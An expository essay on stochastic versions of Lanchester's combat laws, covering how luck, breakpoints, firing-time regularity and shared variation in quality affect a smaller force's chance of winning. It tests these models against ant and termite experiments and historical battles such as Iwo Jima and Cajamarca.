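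In a two-against-two fight that ends with a single survivor, the urn starts with one black ball. The first draw must be black, which adds a white ball. The second draw leaves two balls of one colour and one of the other, and the third makes the numbers equal again with probability 2/3. Multiplying by S/(2N), which is 1/4, gives 1/6. Either side could have the survivor, so the probability of this outcome is twice that, or 1/3.

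The √3 in the deficit formula also comes from the urn. After t draws, the difference between the two colours has a variance of about t/3, whereas the difference between heads and tails after t fair tosses has a variance of t. Duels between equals behave like the coin and open fights like the urn, so a given lead is √3 times as many standard deviations in an open fight as in duels.

From the urn, Kingman and Volkov derived an approximation for the chance of exactly S survivors in a fight between N and N:

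P(S) ≈ √(3/π) × S / N^(3/2) × exp(−3S⁴ / (16N³))

For five survivors from twenty a side, this gives 5.38 percent, compared with an exact 5.40. The mistake in their exact formula, which Magnus Wiktorsson pointed out to them, did not affect this approximation. The corrected formula of 2019, with k running from 1 to N, is:

P(S) = 2S × Σₖ (−1)^(N−k) × k^(2N−S) × (k + S − 1)! / [(N − k)! k! (N + k)!]

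It gives the required 1/3 and 2/3 when each side starts with two fighters. *On Sampling without replacement and OK-Corral urn models* (Kuba, 2010) gives formulas for fights that start with unequal numbers or unequal firepower.

Turner showed that the 3/4 power is one case of a more general result. In an even gunfight, the equations carry both sides towards zero together, but any small departure from equality grows. Many other random processes have a balance point of this kind, and Turner could obtain any power between 1/2 and 1 by varying how fast they approach it and how fast departures grow. The power is 3/4 in the gunfight because its symmetry makes these two speeds equal.

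## Checking the assumptions that decide how much luck matters

Brown's recursion and the bell-curve formula assume that a unit's chance of killing in the next minute never changes, that both sides fight until one has nobody left, and that each unit's luck is independent of the others'. Real fights violate all three assumptions. Some corrections change the smaller side's chance by a few percentage points, while others raise it from one in trillions to nearly one in four.

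### Kills that come at regular intervals

Because each gunner's chance of a kill is constant over time, the model's kill times are memoryless, meaning that the time already spent waiting for a kill doesn't affect how much longer it will take. Real gunners have to load and aim, so very quick kills are rarer than the model assumes and the intervals between kills are more regular.

The distribution of kill times can affect who wins even when the averages are equal. Suppose two duellists each take an hour on average to kill. The erratic one has memoryless kill times, while the methodical one must complete two memoryless steps, loading and aiming, that average half an hour each. Each step has a 2/3 chance of finishing before the erratic duellist's kill, so the methodical duellist wins 2/3 × 2/3, or 44 percent of the time. He wins less often because he seldom kills very quickly.

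*The Two-on-One Stochastic Duel* (Gafarian and Ancker, 1983) derives a general formula for a lone unit against a pair. In its main example, the pair has two-step firing times of this kind. The table uses the formula to show the lone unit's percentage chance of winning when all units are equally fast on average and never miss.

| | Pair memoryless | Pair two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Lone unit memoryless | 16.7 | 20.4 |
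| Lone unit two-step | 11.1 | 13.0 |

The lone unit does best when it kills at irregular intervals and its enemies kill at regular ones. If everyone carries the same weapon and it needs loading, the bottom right corner applies, and the memoryless model overstates the lone unit's chance by almost four percentage points.

The difference matters less for weapons that usually miss. If only one shot in ten kills, the number of shots needed varies so much that the total time to kill is close to memoryless, however regular the individual shots are. Gafarian and Manion (1989), in *Some Two-on-Two Homogeneous Stochastic Combats*, used this to construct a fight that the memoryless model gets wrong. Every unit takes the same average time to kill, and both sides have two-step firing times. Units on side A fire about ten shots in that time, each with a 10 percent chance of killing. Units on side B fire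 just over one shot, with a 90 percent chance. The memoryless model uses only the average time to kill, so it gives each side a 50 percent chance of winning. The exact chances are 58.9 percent for side A and 41.1 percent for side B.

Gafarian and Manion simulated fights as large as 100 against 50 and found that percentage errors like this grew with the size of the battle. A likely reason is that in a fight between similar forces, the average unit makes no more than about one kill before the fight ends, so the time to the first kill matters at any scale. In a large battle, the side with more quick kills builds a lead that has little to do with luck.

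Both papers addressed a common shortcut, in which analysts who knew that firing times were not memoryless still put the average rate into a memoryless model. Gafarian and Ancker concluded that neither this model nor Lanchester's equations satisfactorily approximated their fight of two against one. That judgment is fair for the expected number of survivors, which was off by as much as 44 percent in one of Gafarian and Manion's cases. The errors in the probability of winning are between about four and nine percentage points in these small examples. They are worth correcting with a simulation that uses realistic firing times, but they are too small to make a hopeless fight promising.

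### What the average number of survivors hides

Klemm compared average force levels in the stochastic model with the levels that Lanchester's equations predict. In his main example, 40 units fight 40 that are twice as good. Under the equations, the stronger side has 28.3 units left when the weaker side reaches zero. In the stochastic model, the averages at that moment are 3.2 units for the weaker side and about 28.1 for the stronger side.

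The gap appears because some of the random battles have already ended. Their survivors have nobody left to shoot at, so they cause no more losses. The equations overstate losses because they set average losses in proportion to the average number of enemies, which counts these idle survivors as if they were still firing.

The bell-curve formula gives the weaker side less than a 1 percent chance of winning this battle, even though it has an average of 3.2 units left. Nearly all of those units therefore belong to forces that are losing slightly more slowly than the equations predict. Analysts should measure a small force's survival by the chance that it has units left when the fighting ends, because an average taken at a fixed moment includes forces that will later be destroyed.

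Klemm also found that the gap was negligible during the first half of a battle, largest when the sides were closely matched, and smaller when they stopped fighting earlier. In a battle between two equal sides of 15 units, each side's average at the predicted end was 2.8 units above the prediction if both sides quit when down to three units, and 1.1 units above if they quit at twelve.

In another of his examples, 15 units again fight 15 equals, but one side quits when it is down to twelve units and the other when it is down to six. The equations predict that the more stubborn side wins. Yet when the battle is predicted to end, that side has slightly fewer units on average (11.9) than its opponent (about 12.2), only because it keeps fighting at lower numbers.

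### Quitting before the last unit falls

Breakpoints change the contest from one over total strength to one over how much strength each side is willing to lose. Let m be the number of units at which the smaller force quits and n the number at which the larger force does. Under the square law, Klemm's condition for the smaller side to win in Lanchester's equations becomes:

a(M² − m²) > b(N² − n²)

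The race between two countdowns still works with breakpoints, since each countdown simply ends at the breakpoint and not at zero. The bell-curve formula becomes:

θ = ½[a(M² − m²) − b(N² − n²)] / √([a²(M³ − m³) + b²(N³ − n³)] / 3)

If both sides quit after losing the same share of their units, the equations predict the same winner as in a fight to the finish, but chance has more influence. Ten units beat twelve equally effective units 23 percent of the time when both sides fight to the last, and 28 percent when both quit at half strength. The larger side has less time in a shorter fight to turn its numbers into a decisive lead.

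The effect is much greater, in relative terms, for large forces. If forces of 1,000 and 1,200 units each withdraw after losing 20 percent, Osipov's rough figure, the smaller side's chance of winning rises from about one in 7 trillion to about one in 12,000. That is still hopeless, but it shows how much these tiny probabilities depend on the rule for ending the battle. A win also achieves less, because the losers keep 80 percent of their force.

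Unequal breakpoints matter far more. If the ten never quit and the twelve withdraw after losing three units, the recursion gives the ten an 81 percent chance of winning. If instead the ten withdraw after losing three and the twelve never quit, the ten's chance is 3.5 percent. Only each side's willingness to take losses differs between the two cases, and the range of outcomes is wider than independent chance can produce between forces of this size.

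A force of any size can also win by being willing to take heavier losses than its enemy. Under Lanchester's equations, 1,000 units that fight to the end will beat 1,200 equally effective ones if the 1,200 quit before losing about 45 percent of their number. This helps less against heavier odds, and a force outnumbered three to one can win this way only if the enemy gives up after losing less than 6 percent.

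Hankin studied a different rule, which he called precautionary surrender. A fleet gives up as soon as it falls two ships behind, whatever the size of the fleets. If one fleet has n ships and the other has n − 1, the larger fleet wins with probability:

(3n − 1) / (4n − 2)

The formula comes from considering which fleet loses the next ship. If the smaller fleet does, it is two ships behind and surrenders. If the larger fleet does, the sides are level and each has an even chance of winning. With nine ships against eight, the smaller fleet wins 23.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.8 percent in a fight to the finish.

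Equal percentage breakpoints help the smaller side, but this rule hurts it, because a fleet that starts one ship down is already halfway to surrender. The disadvantage persists in large fleets. A fleet of 1,000 ships has an almost even chance against 1,001 if both sides fight to the end, but with precautionary surrender it wins only about a quarter of the time. If fleets surrender only when they are three ships behind, the smaller fleet's chance approaches about a third as the fleets grow. Hankin had only numerical evidence for that limit, but a series of fair coin tosses would give the same result, and which of two large, nearly equal fleets loses the next ship is close to a coin toss.

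A small force that cares more about surviving than winning may be right to set a low breakpoint, which means it stops fighting after light losses, as long as it can get away. A breakpoint doesn't help a force that surrenders to an enemy intent on destroying it.

### The three-to-one rule

According to a well-known military rule of thumb, an attacker needs at least three times the defender's strength to win. Critics point out that nobody has settled what counts as a unit of strength and that the battle data behind the rule are poor. Under the square law, the rule implies that each defender is nine times as good as an attacker, perhaps because the defender knows the ground and fights from cover.

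*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* tested the rule with 60 attackers and 20 defenders. If both sides quit after losing the same share of their force, whether 30 percent or 90 percent, the fight is even when each defender is nine times as effective as each attacker. If the attackers quit after losing 30 percent and the defenders after losing 50 percent, the defenders need to be only 6.12 times as effective. The paper concludes that whether the rule holds depends on the two sides' relative quality and on each side's tolerance for losses. This agrees with an earlier stochastic model, which the paper follows closely.

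Much of that conclusion comes from Lanchester's equations with breakpoints, which are deterministic. The 6.12 is 9 × 0.51/0.75, where 0.51 and 0.75 are the shares of the square of their force size that the attackers and defenders are willing to lose.

The paper's treatment of luck is harder to accept. Its winning probability compares, at each moment, the likelihood that one side has just reached its limit of losses with the likelihood that the other has. When both sides tolerate the same losses, this probability moves towards 50 percent over time, whichever side is stronger. It describes battles that are still undecided late on, but it is not the overall chance of winning. With unequal tolerances, the paper finds that the defenders keep the advantage even when they are somewhat less than 6.12 times as good. Independent chance does not produce this result, because the formula with breakpoints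 gives defenders who are five times as good only about a 30 percent chance of winning.

The random shocks are also larger than independent casualties would produce. If casualties are independent, the variance in the attackers' losses over a short time is proportional to the number of defenders shooting at them. The paper makes it proportional to the number of defenders multiplied by the number of attackers, because its derivation assigns the whole force's loss rate to each soldier and then adds up the variances over all the soldiers. With 60 attackers, this makes the variance 60 times too large for independent casualties. As a result, the odds depend only on the ratio of the forces, not on their size.

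The paper's stated reason for such large shocks is that the fog of war is greater in big engagements. That may well be true, but uncertainty that grows in proportion to the size of the army is variation shared among soldiers. It needs its own evidence because it can't be derived from soldiers living or dying independently.

### Luck that strikes a whole side

Gafarian and Manion objected to the idea that a thousand soldiers can all engage a thousand others at once, since hills, weather and weapon ranges break large battles into many small ones. Splitting a battle this way doesn't give the smaller side a realistic chance of overall victory, because the luck in the separate fights is independent and averages out. If 1,000 units meet 1,200 in a hundred separate fights of ten against twelve, the smaller side will win about 23 of the fights, give or take four or five, and has practically no chance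 of winning more than half. The fights it wins do leave it with pockets of survivors, which may matter a great deal.

Klemm listed four places where chance could enter a battle model: the timing of casualties, the enemy's starting numbers, the breakpoints and the kill rates. He had studied only the first and did not find it very enlightening. He suggested that random kill rates would be more promising.

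The simplest model of that kind draws a and b at random before the battle, and every unit on a side then fights at that side's rate. A bad draw might represent a poor plan or an enemy who has learned to jam the radios. One then averages the win probability over all possible pairs of rates, weighting each pair by its likelihood.

For example, a force of 1,000 units has almost no chance against 1,200 if the units are known to be equal in quality. Now suppose that relative quality, a/b, is uncertain, and that its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero (equal quality) and a standard deviation of 0.5. In about two battles out of three, a/b then lies between 0.61 and 1.65.

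With independent chance negligible at this scale, the smaller side wins if aM² is greater than bN². This requires:

a/b > (1,200/1,000)² = 1.44

The logarithm of 1.44 is 0.365, which is 0.73 standard deviations above the mean. A bell curve exceeds that level 23 percent of the time, so the smaller side has about a 23 percent chance of winning. The same sum applies to a million against 1.2 million, because only the ratio of the forces enters it. (Ten against twelve also gives 23 percent with independent chance alone, but that is a coincidence.)

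The table shows the smaller side's chance for different amounts of shared variation, measured as the standard deviation of the logarithm of a/b. The figures include both shared variation and independent randomness, and use the bell-curve approximation.

| Forces | None | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 vs 12 | 23% | 24% | 26% | 30% |
| 100 vs 120 | 1% | 3% | 11% | 24% |
| 1,000 vs 1,200 | about 0 | 0.06% | 8% | 23% |
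| 1,000,000 vs 1,200,000 | about 0 | 0.01% | 7% | 23% |

For ten against twelve, the smaller side's chances depend mostly on independent randomness, and even a lot of shared variation adds only seven percentage points. For a thousand against 1,200, they depend almost entirely on shared variation, which the usual stochastic model sets to zero. In a battle of that size, estimating the kill rates carefully matters more than refining the recursion.

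Shared variation of this size rarely lets a badly outnumbered force win. At two to one, the smaller side needs a/b to exceed 4, which happens about 0.3 percent of the time when the standard deviation is 0.5. At three to one, it happens about five times in a million. These figures deserve little trust because they depend on the far tail of an assumed bell curve. But they do show that a large force outnumbered three to one needs a known advantage in quality or stubbornness, or a much wider range of possible outcomes than the one assumed here.

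The same uncertainty can also work against a small force. If an elite force is expected to have twice the enemy's strength, it still has an 8 percent chance of losing, whatever the scale of the battle.

Under the square law, an error in estimating numbers matters about twice as much as an equal percentage error in estimating quality, because strength depends on the square of the numbers. Misjudging the enemy's size by 10 percent distorts the estimate of its strength about as much as misjudging its quality by 20 percent.

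### Shocks during the battle

Kill rates can also change during a fight. Good and bad spells largely cancel out if the rates change every few minutes, but a bad spell that lasts for days can decide the battle. In *Stochastic processes in a discrete model of ground combat*, McLennan-Smith, Nelson and colleagues (2019) simulated 350,000 attackers against 200,000 defenders who could retreat to reduce their losses. On average, the attackers lost 1.5 soldiers for every one the defenders lost. Each day, this ratio took a random shock and then moved a fifth of the way back to its average, so an unusual value faded over several days.

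With the ratio fixed at 1.5, the attackers always win. With daily shocks, their chance of winning falls as the shocks get larger. The paper's abstract states the reverse, but its results section reports a fall, and uncertainty can only lower the chances of a side that is otherwise certain to win. The first few days settled both of the sample battles that the paper describes in detail. In the one the attackers lost, they had several good days later, but by then they were too weak to recover.

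Attackers who won also did so faster and with fewer losses when the daily shocks were large. When the shocks had a standard deviation of 0.1, winning attackers took about 18 days and had 51,000 men left on average. When it was 1.0, they took nine days and had 110,000 left. These averages exclude attackers who lost, so they aren't a reason for an attacker to want more uncertainty.

Chance decides many of the battles in this model, even though hundreds of thousands of men fight in them. The share of its men each army loses in a day depends on the ratio of the forces, not on their absolute size. If both armies and the level at which they surrender were a hundred times smaller, the odds would be the same.

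### Variation and ignorance

The standard deviation of 0.5 in the worked example could mean that relative quality changes from one battle to the next, with the weather, the commanders or the state of the equipment. It could also mean that relative quality is fixed but the analyst doesn't know its value. Either way, the calculation for a single battle gives 23 percent.

Whether quality varies or is merely unknown matters once there is more than one battle. Suppose the thousand units, restored to full strength each time, fight three fresh forces of 1,200. If quality varies independently between battles, they win all three a little over 1 percent of the time, just as the ten did against three fresh forces of twelve. If quality is fixed but unknown, they win almost every battle or lose almost every one, so their chance of winning all three is still about 23 percent. A first victory would then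 show that the smaller side is probably the stronger one, whereas if quality varies independently, the first result does not help predict the next one.

Testing weapons or sending out scouts before the battle can also reduce ignorance. Better information may show that the 23 percent was really close to zero or 100, but it can't remove the variation that arises during the battle itself.

Usually both real variation and ignorance contribute. If they are independent, their variances add, so a standard deviation of 0.3 from real variation and one of 0.4 from ignorance make 0.5 in total. An analyst who reports only the total gives the right odds for one battle but omits the split between the two sources, which is needed for a campaign.

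### A checklist for using the odds

- Find out how regular the kill times are. If most shots kill and loading takes time, simulate the fight with realistic intervals.
- Give each side its own breakpoint, and see how the odds change if one side proves more stubborn than expected.
- Decide whether the question is about winning or about having units left, and whether a force that stops fighting can get away.
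- Put a range on relative quality and on the enemy's numbers before refining anything else, especially if the forces are in the hundreds or more.
- Split that range into real variation and ignorance if there will be more than one battle.
- Ask whether a single event could remove the whole force at once, since no model of separate casualties includes it.

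## Testing the odds against battles and animal fights

The most direct way to test a predicted win probability is to stage the same fight many times and count how often the smaller side wins. When ten units fight twelve of equal individual strength, the square law gives the smaller side a 23 percent chance of winning and the linear law gives it 33 percent. It would take about 150 fights to distinguish the two predictions with reasonable confidence. Human battles can't be repeated, and biologists seldom stage that many animal fights from the same starting position.

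Most researchers test Lanchester's laws by counting casualties rather than wins, because a fight has only one winner but many casualties. Casualties also show how fast a group's strength grows with its numbers, which is where the two laws differ. Biologists were late to use even this kind of test. According to Cerny et al. (2018), earlier studies of dominance between animal species had tested only corollaries of the laws.

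### Counting dead insects

Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, proposed a method that suits ants well. It replaces the square in the square law with an unknown exponent p, so that the smaller force has strength aMᵖ. The square law is the case p = 2 and the linear law is p = 1. If x and y are the numbers still alive at the end, then with the right p this ratio comes out the same, apart from luck, in every fight between the same two kinds of fighter:

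(Mᵖ − xᵖ) / (Nᵖ − yᵖ) = b/a

An experimenter can pit ants from two colonies against each other at several starting ratios, count the survivors, and find the p that keeps the ratio closest to constant. Lopsided fights are the most informative. If forty ants fight ten equally strong opponents until all ten are dead, the forty lose ten under the linear law but only 1.3 under the square law.

Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons expected numbers to matter less in animal fights than the square law predicts. Ants grapple at close range, so the number of encounters depends on the size of both groups, and the tenth ant to join an attack on one victim adds less than the second. Strong fighters are also harder to kill, whereas a better rifle doesn't protect a soldier from bullets. This protection can make fighting ability matter more than numbers. If p is 1 and a fighter's ability protects it as much as it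 harms the enemy, a group outnumbered three to one needs fighters only 1.7 times as good, compared with nine times under the square law.

Nicola Plowes and Eldridge Adams carried out the first such test in *An empirical test of Lanchester's square law* (2005). They set groups of fire ants against each other at different numerical ratios and measured how fast the ants on each side died. The death rates did not fit the square law. Group strength rose roughly in proportion to group size, as under the linear law, even though nothing forced the ants to fight one on one.

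Results for termites fell between the two laws. In *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, Clifton et al. (2022) staged 27 battles in small dishes between workers from paired colonies, at starting numbers of 40 against 10, 25 against 25 and 10 against 40. The larger group had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts. Video of the fights showed that individual termites killed more effectively when nestmates were nearby, which means that the killing rate a rose with group size. It did not show the mechanism Lanchester had in mind.

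The effect seems to be reversed in wood ants. *Fight tactics in wood ants* (2011) found that individuals in smaller groups fight harder. Either result is a problem for the stochastic model, which gives each unit a fixed killing rate. An analyst who measured that rate, *a*, in even fights would misjudge a lopsided one.

### Five strong ants against fifteen weak ones

Most of these experiments used dozens of insects. In *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals*, Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues (2014) put only a few ants of two related species in a dish and counted the survivors every hour for up to five hours. Independent chance should matter most with so few ants. *Lasius paralienus* is slightly larger and wins more duels. *Lasius neglectus*, an invasive species, is weaker but attacks in twos and threes.

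The first two columns of the table give their averages over five fights per row. The last two give the stronger species' relative quality a/b implied by those averages, first under the linear law and then under the square law.

| Start, strong vs weak | Left after five hours | a/b, linear law | a/b, square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 vs 10 | 7.6 vs 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 vs 10 | 4.2 vs 4.4 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
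| 5 vs 11 | 1.2 vs 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 5 vs 12 | 2.0 vs 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 vs 13 | 1.8 vs 3.4 | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| 5 vs 14 | 2.2 vs 10.6 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 5 vs 15 | 1.4 vs 12.6 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

If either law were right, its column would show about the same number in every row. The linear-law column varies by a factor of ten and the square-law column by a factor of five. This slightly favors the square law, but five fights per row are too few for a firm conclusion.

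The jump between the fifth and sixth rows is the oddest result in the table. Thirteen weak ants end up with 3.4 survivors, and fourteen end up with 10.6. One extra ant can hardly account for that difference by itself. It may be due to luck, or the ants in one batch may have been more aggressive than those in the other, which would be an example of variation shared across a whole group.

Santarlasci and colleagues built a stochastic model in which ants join and leave fighting groups at random, much as atoms form molecules. They ran it 100 times to find out how uncertain their fitted rates were. They did not use it to predict how often each side wins, and many of the real fights were unfinished when the time limit was reached.

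### Open ground and obstacles

According to Lanchester, a small force of strong fighters should do better where the enemy cannot surround it. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, tested this with a video game and then with ants.

*Ant warfare* (Lymbery, Webber and Didham, 2023), an account for general readers, reports results from battles in the video game *Age of Empires II*. On an open map, nine strong infantry units called Teutonic Knights could beat up to about 50 weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen. On a map where water barriers funnelled the attackers, the nine could beat 70.

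Those two thresholds give a rough estimate of how far the obstacles changed the law. If the square law held on the open map, each Knight was worth (50/9)², or about 31 Swordsmen. Under a linear law, nine such Knights could have held off about 280 Swordsmen. They held off 70, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.7. Assuming that the obstacles changed nothing else, they moved the fight only part of the way from the square law towards duels.

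For the live version, the researchers put 20 Australian meat ants in plastic containers with up to 200 Argentine ants, which are much smaller and always lose one-on-one. Some containers were bare and others had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips, as predicted. *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat* reports a similar pattern in fire ants, where colonies with fewer, larger workers lost more workers in open arenas than in tunnels.

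The meat ants won every trial, as ZME Science reported, so the experiment measured their losses, not their chance of winning. Nearly all the animal studies have this limitation. They give good evidence that terrain changes how much numbers matter, and fairly good evidence that the exponent is usually below 2. Both findings are encouraging for small forces, because the linear law gives them better odds than the square law does. But the win probabilities remain almost untested.

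### Compiled battle records

Military historians can study thousands of much larger fights. In Osipov's early list of 38 battles, the smaller side won ten. Christopher Lawrence of the Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that compiles data on past battles, examined 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and 628 engagements from 1904 to 1991. For each he compared the ratio of attackers to defenders with the ratio of their casualties.

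Under the square law, equally effective armies should lose men in inverse proportion to their numbers while the fight lasts, so an attacker with three times the defender's numbers would take a third of the defender's losses. A 1958 US Army manual used this rule to assess casualties in exercises. Lawrence found little sign of it in either dataset. The pattern also didn't change much between the older battles and the modern ones, although Lanchester had claimed that modern weapons increased the value of concentration.

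Lawrence thought the data were mostly noise, though he remarked that if any curve fitted his scatter of points, it would be a hyperbola. The square law predicts this shape because one ratio should fall as the other rises. But two unrelated ratios would produce much the same pattern. Few battles have an extreme value of either ratio, so almost none have extreme values of both, and the points lie near the two axes.

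His explanation is that numbers affect casualties indirectly, by helping to decide who wins. The losers then suffer heavily as they run or surrender. At Tippermuir in 1644, a Royalist force caused about 3,000 casualties among Scottish Covenanters and suffered only one, reportedly self-inflicted. A rout would explain these losses, which are too lopsided to result from any plausible killing rate.

Rubio-Campillo (2016), in *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, compared several laws using more than a thousand land battles from 1620 to 1905. His study is closer to the stochastic models than most studies are, because it allows for shared variation by drawing the relative quality of the two armies at random for each battle.

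Earlier work on the same list had favored a third rule, the logarithmic law, under which each side loses a fixed share of its own men however many enemies it faces. This corresponds to an exponent of zero. Rubio-Campillo found decisive evidence for a version of it in which both armies tire as the battle goes on. But fatigue slows both armies equally in his equations, so it hardly affects the ratio of their losses, and the list has only total losses for each battle. It is unclear how these data could separate the tiring version from the ordinary one so clearly. The simulation advances in steps and stops once an army reaches its recorded losses, so the tiring version may have fit better simply because its smaller steps ended closer to the recorded figures.

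An army's losses might depend on its own size for several reasons. Johnson and MacKay (2015), in *Fight the power*, cite a study of troops training with automatic weapons. Fire pinned the men down, they controlled their own fire poorly, and each side took hits roughly in proportion to its own numbers. A large army also offers more targets, and its soldiers get in each other's way. Robert Helmbold, one of Osipov's translators, had proposed in the 1960s that each soldier becomes less effective as his side's numerical superiority grows.

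Casualty fits seem to underestimate how much army size contributes to victory, probably for the reason Lawrence gives. Taken literally, an exponent of zero would mean that two armies of equal quality that each quit after losing a fifth of their men have even chances at any ratio of sizes. Osipov's list makes that hard to believe. If size didn't matter, the smaller side should have won about 19 of the 38 battles, and the chance of it winning ten or fewer would have been only about 0.3 percent.

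The Prussian military theorist Clausewitz thought numbers mattered a great deal. In a passage that the Dupuy Institute reprints, he could find only two modern European victories over an enemy at least twice as strong, both by Frederick the Great. Frederick beat 80,000 Austrians with about 30,000 men at Leuthen, and 50,000 men with 25,000 at Rossbach. For large armies, the record looks much as the model with shared variation would suggest, with upsets fairly common when the sides are close in size and very rare at two to one.

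### What daily losses can show

Battles with daily figures offer a more detailed test, because a model has to match the whole course of the fight. The famous early success was J. H. Engel's *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), which fitted the square law to the American landing on Iwo Jima in 1945, where about 73,000 Americans fought some 21,500 Japanese. The predicted number of Americans still in action followed the real number closely. The Japanese lost even though, at the fitted rates, each defender was about five times as effective as an attacker.

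Engel had daily figures only for the Americans. He knew roughly how many Japanese there were at the start and assumed that none were left at the end. He used the model's own equations to calculate the Japanese numbers in between, which made the test easier to pass.

Later studies had daily data for both sides but agreed less. Jerome Bracken (1995) found that the linear law best fitted the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45. Ronald Fricker (1998) added the rest of the campaign and the air sorties and concluded that neither of Lanchester's laws fitted. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) found that a wide range of models fitted the Ardennes and the 1943 battle of Kursk about equally well, and that none of the basic laws fitted very well. Johnson and MacKay, reviewing this literature, call the evidence for the square law in battle outcomes "scant" and say that results on land and in the air more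 often resemble the linear law.

The laws are hard to tell apart in these battles partly because the armies didn't shrink enough. Suppose two armies each fall to 90 percent of their starting strength. Daily losses should then drop by 10 percent under the square law and by 19 percent under Lanchester's linear law for fire into an area. Real daily losses can easily double or halve because one side attacks or the weather worsens, and swings that large hide a nine-point difference. An analyst who adds separate killing rates for each phase of the battle can also make almost any law fit.

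So an equation that closely fits a battle's daily losses after the event might still have given the wrong odds beforehand, when its rates had to be guessed.

### How the records mislead

The counts are uncertain. Chroniclers exaggerate enemy numbers, and it is often unclear whether a figure includes men who were miles away or never fired. Lawrence's force ratios use the number of men deployed, which may differ greatly from the number engaged. His casualty figures include the missing and captured, so a force that surrendered can appear to have had many men killed or wounded.

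Commanders also choose many of their battles. An outnumbered general tends to fight when he has good troops, good ground or a plan, and to retreat otherwise. In the earlier example, a thousand men have a 23 percent chance against 1,200 because nobody knows which side is better. If their commander did know, and fought only when his side was stronger, the thousand would win every recorded battle, but their chance in a battle they could not avoid would still be 23 percent. Historical success rates are therefore likely to overstate the chances of small forces that have no choice about fighting.

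Defensive positions add to this. Trevor Dupuy estimated, in figures the Dupuy Institute also reprints, that defending multiplies a force's strength by between about 1.3 and more than 3, depending on the ground and the time to prepare. If a factor of 3 applied to relative quality, it would offset odds of about 1.7 to one in an open fight and three to one in duels. Such a defender's victory would look like an upset in a list that gives only headcounts.

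Few battles end in annihilation, so most of the historical record concerns which side quit first. The level of losses at which a side quits, called its breakpoint, is among the hardest things to measure after a battle.

### Luck or quality?

When a small force wins, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, can help judge whether the force was lucky or better than it looked. The rule multiplies the odds between these two explanations before the battle by the ratio of how likely a win was under each.

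Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the smaller side's units are twice as good as the enemy's, and a 90 percent chance that they are equal. The smaller side then wins an open fight to the finish. The table shows the probability the observer should now give to the smaller side's units being twice as good.

| Forces | Chance of winning if equal | If twice as good | Belief in quality after the win |
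|---|---|---|---|
| 10 vs 12 | 23% | 75% | 27% |
| 100 vs 120 | 1% | 98% | 92% |
| 1,000 vs 1,200 | about 0 | about 100% | about 100% |

Luck is still the more likely explanation for the result of the smallest fight, but independent luck can't explain the result of the largest. However, the quality that the observer infers includes any shared variation on the day, so a single result can't show whether the advantage would last.

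Johnson and MacKay compare two similar battles in Wyoming between the US Army and Sioux warriors led by Crazy Horse. In 1866, two thousand Sioux surrounded Captain William Fetterman's 81 men and killed them all. The next year, Captain J. N. Powell had 26 soldiers and a few armed civilians against about a thousand Sioux. His men had new breech-loading rifles, several thousand rounds and a corral of wagons to shoot from. The Sioux attacked on foot up a narrow ravine, where the men in front blocked the aim of those behind, and after several hours they withdrew.

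Both forces faced odds of roughly 25 to one or worse. If all the fighters had been equal and able to shoot, Powell's party would have had no realistic chance, so some large advantage must explain its survival. Fetterman's fate suggests that an American soldier was not inherently a match for 25 Sioux. The rifles, the cover and the ravine differed between the two fights and are more likely causes. The Sioux also had a breakpoint, and Powell survived because they gave up when he was nowhere near destroying them.

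### Cajamarca

Probably the most famous victory by a tiny force took place at Cajamarca, in the Andes of northern Peru, on 16 November 1532. Francisco Pizarro had 168 Spaniards, 62 of them on horseback. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had just won a civil war and was camped nearby with an army that historians usually put at between 40,000 and 80,000. He accepted an invitation to meet Pizarro in the town square and came with about 6,000 attendants, most of them unarmed or lightly armed. The Spaniards charged out of the surrounding buildings, killed at least 2,000 people and seized Atahualpa, without losing any of their own men.

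The first hypothesis is that the two sides were equals in a fair fight and the Spaniards were lucky. This calculation counts only the 6,000 and leaves out the army outside the town. If the fight was a series of duels, 168 equals would win about once in 10^1,500 battles. In an open fight under the square law, they would win about once in 10^7,000. An explanation that gave the Spaniards even a 10 percent chance would make their victory so much more probable that it would outweigh anyone's prior belief in a fair fight.

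Several explanations remain once luck is rejected, and the attrition model can help to choose between them. One is that each Spaniard was a far better fighter, with a horse, steel armor and a sword against clubs and slings. To match 6,000 opponents, each would have had to be worth about 36 of them in duels or 1,275 in the open. Explaining the absence of Spanish deaths requires an even larger advantage in duels, where a run of 2,000 kills without a loss has less than a 5 percent chance unless each man is at least about 670 times as good as his enemy.

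Later fighting in Peru rules out anything near 670 to one as a general measure of Spanish quality. A year after Cajamarca, Inca warriors caught 40 Spanish horsemen on a steep slope at Vilcaconga and killed five or six. During the Inca rising of 1536, the general Quizo Yupanqui trapped relief columns in mountain gorges, where his men rolled boulders onto them. One column lost almost all of its roughly 70 horsemen. In the same year, though, fewer than 200 Spaniards and their native allies held Cuzco for months against tens of thousands. The Spanish advantage was still large, especially for cavalry on level ground.

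Most of the gap must come from surprise and from the number of people who actually fought back. The attendants in the square had come for a meeting and could barely defend themselves, so b, the rate at which each of them killed Spaniards, was close to zero. The army outside never attacked. The loss of one man, its captured ruler, had in effect brought it to its breakpoint. The figure of 168 against 80,000 is a fairly accurate count of the people in the valley, but it is the wrong input for an attrition model.

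### The expeditions that failed

Pizarro is famous because he won. Other small expeditions met very different ends:

- In 1517, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Yucatán with about 110 men. Maya warriors at Champotón killed around half of them, and he died of his wounds.
- In 1521, Ferdinand Magellan waded ashore on the Philippine island of Mactan with about 50 men, to face some 1,500 by his chronicler's count. The islanders killed him and drove the rest back to their boats.
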